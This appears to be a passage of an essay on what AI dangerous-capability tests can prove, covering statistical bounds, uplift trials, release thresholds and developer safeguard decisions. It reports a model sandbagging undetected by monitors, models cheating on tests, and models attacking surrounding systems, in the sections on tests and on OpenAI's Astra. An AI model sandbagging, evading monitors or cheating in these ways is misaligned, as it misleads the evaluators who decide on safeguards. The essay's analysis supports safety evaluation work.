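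A model's success on a test is stronger evidence that it has a dangerous capability than a failure is that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient" to rule out a harmful capability, which leaves open the possibility that better tests could.

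Testers still want an upper limit. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a process that produces such a limit. The tester chooses a measure of harm, builds a safe task that resembles the harmful one, tries to get the model's best possible performance on it, and extrapolates from the result to real use. An error at any stage can make the limit too low. AISI recommends that anyone arguing that a model lacks a capability also provide evidence that the elicitation was good enough. It adds that confidence in such an argument should fall as the model's scores approach the level that would require stronger safeguards.

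Testers can get that evidence by trying the same procedure on a model already known to have the capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows why they also need to know how often the procedure gives a positive result for a safe model. Suppose it gives a positive result for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A negative result is then nine times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one (90% against 10%), which makes it strong evidence of safety. If the procedure instead gives a positive result for 85% of safe models, a negative result is only 1.5 times as likely from a safe one (15% against 10%). Kaur found that developers almost never report how well their procedures work on models known to be dangerous.

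### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested might perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test helps little, because the model could be failing on purpose every time.

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, they think there is a 10% chance that it will recognise the tests and fail all of them deliberately. After a very long run of failures, they can dismiss the possibility that the model has the capability and was merely unlucky. The remaining possibilities are that it lacks the capability (50%) or has it and is hiding it (0.5 × 0.1 = 5%). The chance that it is dangerous is therefore

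$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.50} = 9\%$$

and a thousand more failures would leave it at 9%. To get it any lower, the testers need different evidence, such as signs of deliberate failure in the model's written reasoning.

The 10% in this example is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, but this isn't evidence that the model was sandbagging. The behaviour METR caught most clearly was cheating, which would have raised its score.

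### Test tasks and real tasks

AISI's simulated networks have no staff defending them and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Failures can also be misleading. In "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, the early version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computer systems it had to get through first, so the result shows little about how well it could attack the equipment itself.

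METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can replace two days of an engineer's work. It is less reassuring about misuse, because success is easy to check in some harmful tasks, such as hacking, where the attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

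Testing a model on undefended networks makes it look more dangerous than it is, while a low token limit makes it look less dangerous. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out, so evaluators can't simply widen or shift the interval from ten attempts to account for them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift studies avoid some of these problems by testing people instead of models. In 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work relevant to biological threats. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. CSIS summarises the result as showing no significant effect.

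Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people in the AI group and 5 of 76 in the other group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but because so few people succeeded, an approximate 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.22 to 2.8. The data are compatible with AI cutting novices' chances of success by about three-quarters or nearly tripling them.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to decide in advance how much uplift would be worrying, such as a fivefold increase, and to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, a trial of this size would detect a fivefold increase about 99% of the time. It would detect a doubling only about 28% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take roughly 1,050 people.

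Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers who find no significant difference to test whether any effect is small enough to ignore. By that standard, the trial is fairly good evidence that the models didn't multiply novices' success by five, but it can't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues pooled results from the separate tasks in a post-hoc analysis and estimated an uplift of 1.4 times, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so this estimate doesn't establish danger either.

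The trial is also weak evidence about current models, because developers have released much stronger ones since mid-2025, and it does not apply to trained biologists, who might use the same advice better or need it less.

Another study described by CSIS found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure. The success rate this implies depends on how many would have succeeded with the internet alone. If 10% would have, 4.7 times the odds means 34%, and if 50% would have, it means 82%. CSIS points out that the study measured writing, and that carrying out a plan also takes materials and practical skill.

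The usual measure of uplift, which divides performance with AI by performance without it, is unreliable when successes are very rare. If people succeed only with AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. But if AI made no difference and only one person in the trial succeeded, that person would be in the AI group about half the time, and the ratio would be infinite by chance.

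### What zero successes prove

A model that never succeeds may still have some chance of success. If that chance is $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the probability of no successes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three approximates the highest plausible success rate after a run of failures with no successes by dividing three by the number of attempts. After ten failures, it gives 30%, which is too high because the approximation is poor for so few trials; the exact limit is 26%. After 520 failures, the exact limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

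AdvBench, a widely used test of whether models produce harmful answers, has 520 prompts. Kaur, in a preprint from the security company APIsec, uses this number to show how quickly the required number of trials grows as harmful answers become rarer. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, testers need 299 trials to have less than a 5% chance of seeing none. At 0.1% they need 2,995, and at 0.01% they need 29,956.

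Kaur concludes that when harm is fairly common, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The calculation compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, which would produce about five and about three harmful answers respectively. One harmful answer is fewer than either rate predicts, so it also favours the lower rate. Both results are therefore good news, the clean one more so, and the comparison gives no reason to discount a warning.

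The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Test prompts often come in families with similar wording, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the correction used earlier for repeated runs makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 274 independent ones, which roughly doubles the upper limit, to 1.1%.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. Testers choose a success rate that would be unacceptable and conclude that the capability is absent only if so few successes would be unlikely at that rate. With a limit of 1% and a 5% chance of error, they need 299 failures in a row, or 473 trials if they allow one success. "Absent" here means rarer than the limit, since even one genuine success proves that the model can do the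 task.

A safe model can fail this test, since one with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential version, in which the testers check the evidence after each trial and stop when it is strong enough. This version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Because the stopping rule is fixed in advance, repeated checking doesn't raise the error rate as it could in Epstein's clinical benchmark.

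Testers who check many capabilities need a stricter error limit for each test. With ten separate tests and a 5% chance of error in each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one dangerous capability could reach 40%. The standard correction lowers the limit to 0.5% per test, which raises the number of failures required to clear a capability from 299 to 528. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against such strict corrections in uplift studies. Both recommendations make sense, because a correction makes it harder to declare a model dangerous in an uplift study but harder to declare one safe in a test for absence.

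Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited findings of "no capability" used too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

### From one attempt to many

Even if the upper limit on the success rate of one attempt is low, the risk can be high when an attacker makes many attempts. At a success rate of 0.57%, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the risk over a thousand attempts is at most 1%, testers would need about 300,000 failed attempts.

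Testers can reduce that number by dividing a task into milestones and starting the model at each one. If a model has to pass four milestones in a row and has at most a 9% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all four is below 1 in 10,000. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini models this way on a four-milestone task, with ten runs per milestone, and each model failed all forty runs.

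What we can conclude from those failures depends on what happens after a mistake. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts at individual milestones a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If each mistake sends the model back to the start, forty failures support a limit of 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the model keeps its progress, the limit is only 10.

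The difference grows quickly. For 50 attempts, the same forty failures mean the chance of finishing is at most about 0.3% if mistakes erase progress, but could be as high as 65% if they don't. An attacker who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so the 65% limit is probably closer to the truth for many cyberattacks.

Both figures also assume that the model does no better in a real attack than it did when testers started it at each milestone, and that it can't reach the goal by another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone tests underestimated how often models could complete the whole task.

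## What can an uncertain capability score justify?

When a model repeatedly fails a task, evaluators can estimate a likely upper limit on its success rate. But to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to add, a developer needs to know how much harm it might do, which capability tests don't measure.

### Test results, thresholds and harm

Arguments about dangerous models often run three numbers together:

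- the success rate in a test, such as the 6 out of 10 simulated network attacks that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed
- the probability that the model is past a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which its developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards
- the probability that serious harm will follow if the developer releases the model

A 60% success rate against a practice network doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that a model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to reach that threshold. A model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. The success rate is some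 evidence about both abilities, but it was measured on a network that nobody was defending.

The probability of harm also depends on who can use the model, what else they would need, and how well their targets defend themselves. For this reason, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) leaves harm out of its mathematical model of how likely tests are to detect dangers of different severity.

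Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is past a threshold, and a 5% chance that a model past it would cause a catastrophe if released without protection. The chance that releasing this model without protection causes a catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, assuming that a model below the threshold can't cause one.

### Safeguards above 2%, withholding above 29%

The decision threshold from the parole example, $A/(A+B)$, applies here too. $A$ is the loss from acting needlessly, and $B$ is the net loss from failing to act when action was needed. The losses in this example are invented. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, releasing a model past the capability threshold causes 5% of that loss on average, so $B$ is 50. We assume that safeguards cause a loss of 1, that withholding a harmless model causes a loss of 20, and that either measure would prevent all of the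 harm.

| Action | A | B | Justified above | Expected cost of acting at 10% | Expected cost of not acting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 1 | 50 | 2% | 0.9 | 5 |
| Withhold the model | 20 | 50 | 29% | 18 | 5 |

If the model has a 10% chance of being past the threshold, the developer should add safeguards and release it. The testers don't need to believe that the model is dangerous, because even a 10% chance makes the expected loss without safeguards far greater than their cost.

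The 2% and 29% are probabilities that the model is past the threshold. A developer that compared them with the 0.5% chance of a catastrophe would count the 5% twice, because it is already part of $B$, and would wrongly conclude that even safeguards weren't worthwhile.

The threshold for withholding depends heavily on the assumed losses. If a catastrophe were 20 times as bad, $B$ would be 1,000 and withholding would be justified above 2%. The table also assumes that the public loses nothing when a dangerous model is withheld. If the public lost 20 in that case too, $B$ would fall to 30 and the threshold would rise to 40%. Two people can therefore agree about a test result but disagree about release, as the patients and clinicians did about restraints. They are much less likely to disagree about safeguards that impose little burden.

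A negative test result can justify dropping the safeguards if the test is good enough. A negative result from the better of Kaur's two example procedures, which flagged few safe models, would lower the 10% probability to about 1.2%, below the 2% threshold. A negative result from the other procedure, which flagged most safe models, would lower it only to about 7%, so the developer should keep the safeguards.

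### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having found that the model needed them. The company's policy required these protections unless Anthropic had shown that the model was "sufficiently far below" a capability threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an inconclusive test leads to more protection.

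According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing these protections while its best model still did not require them. The protections were narrow. Classifiers, smaller models that check inputs and outputs, blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls were meant to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that copying such large files would take long enough for staff to notice.

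Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Being able to relax the protections later reduces the harm from a false alarm, just as regular review does for detention. The company can also keep testing a model while people use it.

Anthropic has since divided the chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 means that a model could replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a new one. The company's recent judgements have mostly been "CB-1 but not CB-2", with differing confidence:

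- For Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic called the finding on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.
- For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic gave the same two answers.
- For Mythos 5.1, a September model open only to vetted users, Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty". It released the general-access version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the biological safeguards it was already using.
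- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model, got the protections of Opus 5. Anthropic describes this as "treating it as having" CB-1 capabilities.

"Not CB-2" is a best guess about which side of a threshold the model is on, and a best guess can be reasonable but still leave a chance of error large enough to matter. If Anthropic thought there was a 20% chance that Mythos 5.1 was past the CB-2 threshold, it could truthfully report that the model probably hadn't crossed it. Given the figures in the table, Anthropic would still need safeguards strong enough for a model that had crossed it.

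A model below the threshold can still do harm. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but said in the same passage that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A calculation that gives each level of ability its own expected loss would therefore be better than one that treats every model as either harmless or dangerous.

The company has partly moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. *Section 2*, hugobowne's notes on the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a revised February 2026 policy that puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. According to the notes, the model had reached the top of many of the concrete tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low involved judgement calls. An overall judgement can use more kinds of evidence than a cutoff, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

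### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has also applied safeguards before it was sure that a model needed them. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards and more testing. In February 2026 it released the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Treating a model as High means applying safeguards, which a developer can do without deciding whether the model has the capability.

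On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra has Critical cyber capability, the next level up. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own framework required it to slow development until suitable safeguards were in place.

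On 1 September OpenAI went further and said it believed that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but that score alone couldn't settle the matter because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test with 20 more recently published flaws. While working on it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke out of the browser's sandbox and took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. Those attacks are close to what the threshold describes, whereas a perfect score on known flaws is only indirect evidence that Astra meets it.

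OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra two days later. The company made the model broadly available but initially limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later.

Once a developer accepts that a model is past the threshold, more capability testing can't justify releasing it, so the case for release has to rest on the safeguards. Suppose withholding Astra would cost 20, because defenders and other users would go without it, and the other costs stay the same. Releasing it with safeguards costs 1 plus whatever part of the expected loss of 50 the safeguards fail to prevent. Release therefore costs less than withholding only if the safeguards prevent more than 62% of that loss. If the expected loss were 1,000, they would have to prevent more than 98%.

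OpenAI's published results are encouraging but don't supply that percentage. Astra refused 91.5% of the company's test attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt by a real attacker independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Other safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring, might still catch the attacker.

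In another test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, no attempts in 100 independent tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

OpenAI also reported that when testers instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. This makes future low scores less trustworthy and a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting sandbagging. The finding doesn't show that Astra would underperform on purpose unprompted, and OpenAI found the model less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall.

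### Safety margins in the EU's code of practice

The companies made these decisions under their own policies. In Europe, the AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary.

The code's chapter on safety, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, asks developers to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to account for uncertainty about:

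- the model itself, which may become more capable after the assessment
- the assessment, because of weak elicitation, for example, or because similar assessments have been wrong before
- the safeguards, which users may get around or switch off

If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer has to restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It also has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

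The code doesn't set a size for the margin, but a developer could use the threshold formula to choose one. Suppose a tier begins at a true ability of 60 on a 100-point scale, and the testers' uncertainty about the true ability follows a normal curve centred on the measured score, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Safeguards are justified once there is a 2% chance that the true ability is above 60, which happens at a measured score of about 39. Withholding is justified at a 29% chance, or a score of about 54. The two decisions therefore need different margins, about 21 points for safeguards and 6 for withholding.

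Such a margin is consistent with the earlier result that an interval's width doesn't affect a single decision. That result applies when the estimate is itself the probability in the formula. Here the estimate is a test score, and the testers need its spread to calculate the probability that the model is past the tier.

If testers expect weak elicitation to make scores too low, they should correct for that before adding the margin. With an expected shortfall of 15 points, a measured score of about 24 or higher would justify safeguards, and about 39 or higher would justify withholding.

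Developers following the code must also report the margin they used, explain why the risk is acceptable, and name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report goes to the EU's AI Office.

### Do published tests support the developers' conclusions?

Outside readers have often found such explanations missing. Stein-Perlman reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), when the leading models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. His main complaint was that developers published scores that often looked high and then concluded the model was safe, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

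OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model scored close to the maximum on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, but didn't state what result would have shown that they could already do so. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern, and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than Opus 4. That comparison can't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because both models could have been past the threshold.

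He also gave examples of weak elicitation:

| Test | Developer's score | Score with a different method |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |
| One set of cyber tests, a Meta model | 5% | 100% (other researchers) |
| AI research test, Google DeepMind | about 0.15 (one attempt) | about 0.72 (several attempts) |

These gaps are far larger than most sampling errors in this field. He picked the examples because they were bad, so they show how large the error can be but not how large it typically is. In the Meta case, better testing still didn't show that the model was dangerous, so the company's conclusion was right, but its original evidence didn't support it. The DeepMind scores measure different things, and the higher one is more relevant to a user who can try several times and keep the best result.

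The developers' documents contain partial answers. Anthropic had said that its research-task scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's, which may be true but doesn't explain why METR got so much more out of the same model. A stronger answer is that developers now often treat a model as CB-1 or High as a precaution, so they no longer need their tests to prove that the capability is absent. Anthropic has also become more open about its doubts, as its comments on Mythos 5 show, and OpenAI described the specific feats that led it to rate Astra as Critical.

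This answers the criticism better for findings of danger than for findings of safety. A model that breaks into a hardened browser has demonstrated that capability. To conclude "not CB-2", the developer still has to argue from the model's failures and shortcomings, and readers still need to know which results would have changed the developer's mind.

In the comments on the essay, one reader defended high bars for declaring a model dangerous. He argued that a high score exaggerates how useful a model would be in practice, because tests don't require it to keep track of long projects or learn as it goes. This is a fair reason not to infer danger from a high score, but if the tests measure real ability so poorly, they can't establish safety either. The same reader couldn't see why Anthropic had judged one of its two models possibly dangerous and the other not.

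Stein-Perlman doubted that test results would change much about what companies did. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra within about a day of deciding it couldn't rule out the Critical level, which is some evidence against his view. Tests weren't the only cause of the wider slowdown, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to both the preliminary evidence about Astra and the attack by its agents on Hugging Face.

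A critic can accept a decision while distrusting the method behind it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*) thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3, but he also thought its process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

The EU's code addresses several of these complaints. Developers must report how they elicited the model's abilities and, where relevant, how its scores compare with people's. They must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show an official what a test is like, but they are too few to show how often the grading is wrong. Even if none of the five contained a mistake, the true share of mistakes could be as high as 45%.

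### Accepting a score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

A safety case is one way to make the reasoning explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI and illustrates several kinds of reasoning with short examples.

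In one example of statistical reasoning, an organisation has a hypothetical AI system for analysing processes and a risk score limit of 0.25. Testing and field data give an estimate of 0.18, so the organisation accepts the system.

The example doesn't specify what the score measures or how much data it rests on. Suppose it is a failure rate.

| Trials | Failures | Rate | 95% interval | Whole interval below 25%? |
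|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 18% | 10% to 31% | No |
| 300 | 54 | 18% | 14% to 23% | Yes |

If the true failure rate were 25%, nine or fewer failures in 50 trials would happen by chance about 16% of the time, and 54 or fewer in 300 trials less than 1% of the time. Nine in 50 and 54 in 300 are both 18%, but only the larger test is strong enough to support the claim that the true rate is below 25%. At an observed rate of 18%, about 150 trials would be enough to support that claim.

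If the organisation only wanted the option with the lower expected cost, and 25% were its break-even point, a score of 0.18 could be good enough even from 50 trials. But a safety case is meant to show that a system meets its limit. For software, the usual remedy for too few trials is to run another hundred.

If 0.18 were an index that combined likelihood and severity, neither interval would apply. The organisation would first have to define the index, justify the 0.25, and work out how errors in each component affect the total.

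The example is worse than the method it illustrates. One argument pattern that Lee and colleagues recommend requires the risk rate to be below the limit "within statistical confidence interval", and another requires the developer to carry uncertainty through to the final figure.

Lee and colleagues apply the method to a pilot system in which an AI model replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. In a trial with 200 artificial bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI system and 3.0% with two people, against a limit of 5%. They describe statistical tests confirming that the result was within tolerance. If 2.8% were the share of bids on which the reviewers disagreed, its interval would be 1.3% to 6.1%, which extends above the limit. But 2.8% of 200 is 5.6 bids, which is not a whole number, so the figure is probably some kind of average, which can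 have a narrower interval. Readers can't judge the margin without knowing what the figure measures.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

A court must justify detaining a man for what he might do because detention takes away his liberty, whereas a company that has to delay a model or add a filter loses money and time. The company also has no right to expose others to serious danger merely because nobody has proved that the danger exists. It built the model, profits from releasing it, and has the access and money to run more tests. These are reasons to make the developer show that a release is acceptably safe, as the EU's code does.

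A workable rule has to name a probability, such as requiring less than a 2% chance that a model is past the capability threshold before it is released without safeguards, and the kinds of evidence that count. It should set both before anyone sees the results, as Epstein recommended for regulators' standards. Requiring proof that a dangerous capability is absent wouldn't work, because no finite number of failed tests can prove that. Every model would fall short, whatever its test results.

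False alarms also harm people other than the developer. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with ASL-3. If restrictions keep defenders from finding flaws while attackers use some other model, they could increase the harm they were meant to prevent. Proving safety also burdens small companies more than large ones, so a strict rule could protect the companies that already dominate the market. The EU's code lets smaller firms submit less detailed reports, although being small doesn't make a firm's model less dangerous.

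Competition also weakens the case for withholding. If a rival would soon release an equally capable model, withholding this one prevents less harm. If 60% of the expected loss would happen anyway, $B$ falls from 50 to 20 and the threshold for withholding rises from 29% to 50%. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them withholds its model. A rule that binds all of them would return the threshold to 29%.

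The comparison with detention changes most when a developer publishes a model's weights. A man held needlessly for two years can't get that time back, whereas a company that withholds a harmless model can release it later. Publishing the weights can't be undone, because anyone may have copied them and can remove the safeguards. The EU's code mentions recalling a model, but a recall can only work while the developer controls the copies. The code also lists withholding the weights from download at first as an example of a safeguard.

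Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that a model is past the threshold, with an expected loss of 50 if it is. Publishing the weights then has an expected loss of 5. If the developer instead hosts the model on its own computers, and could detect the danger and withdraw the model in time to prevent 80% of the harm, the expected loss falls to 1. Publishing now is worthwhile only if users would lose more than 4 in benefits by waiting. Withdrawal offers little protection against harm that happens all at once, or after someone has already learned what they needed from the model. Even a hosted release is partly irreversible for such harms, so the developer needs strong evidence about its safeguards before the first user gets access.
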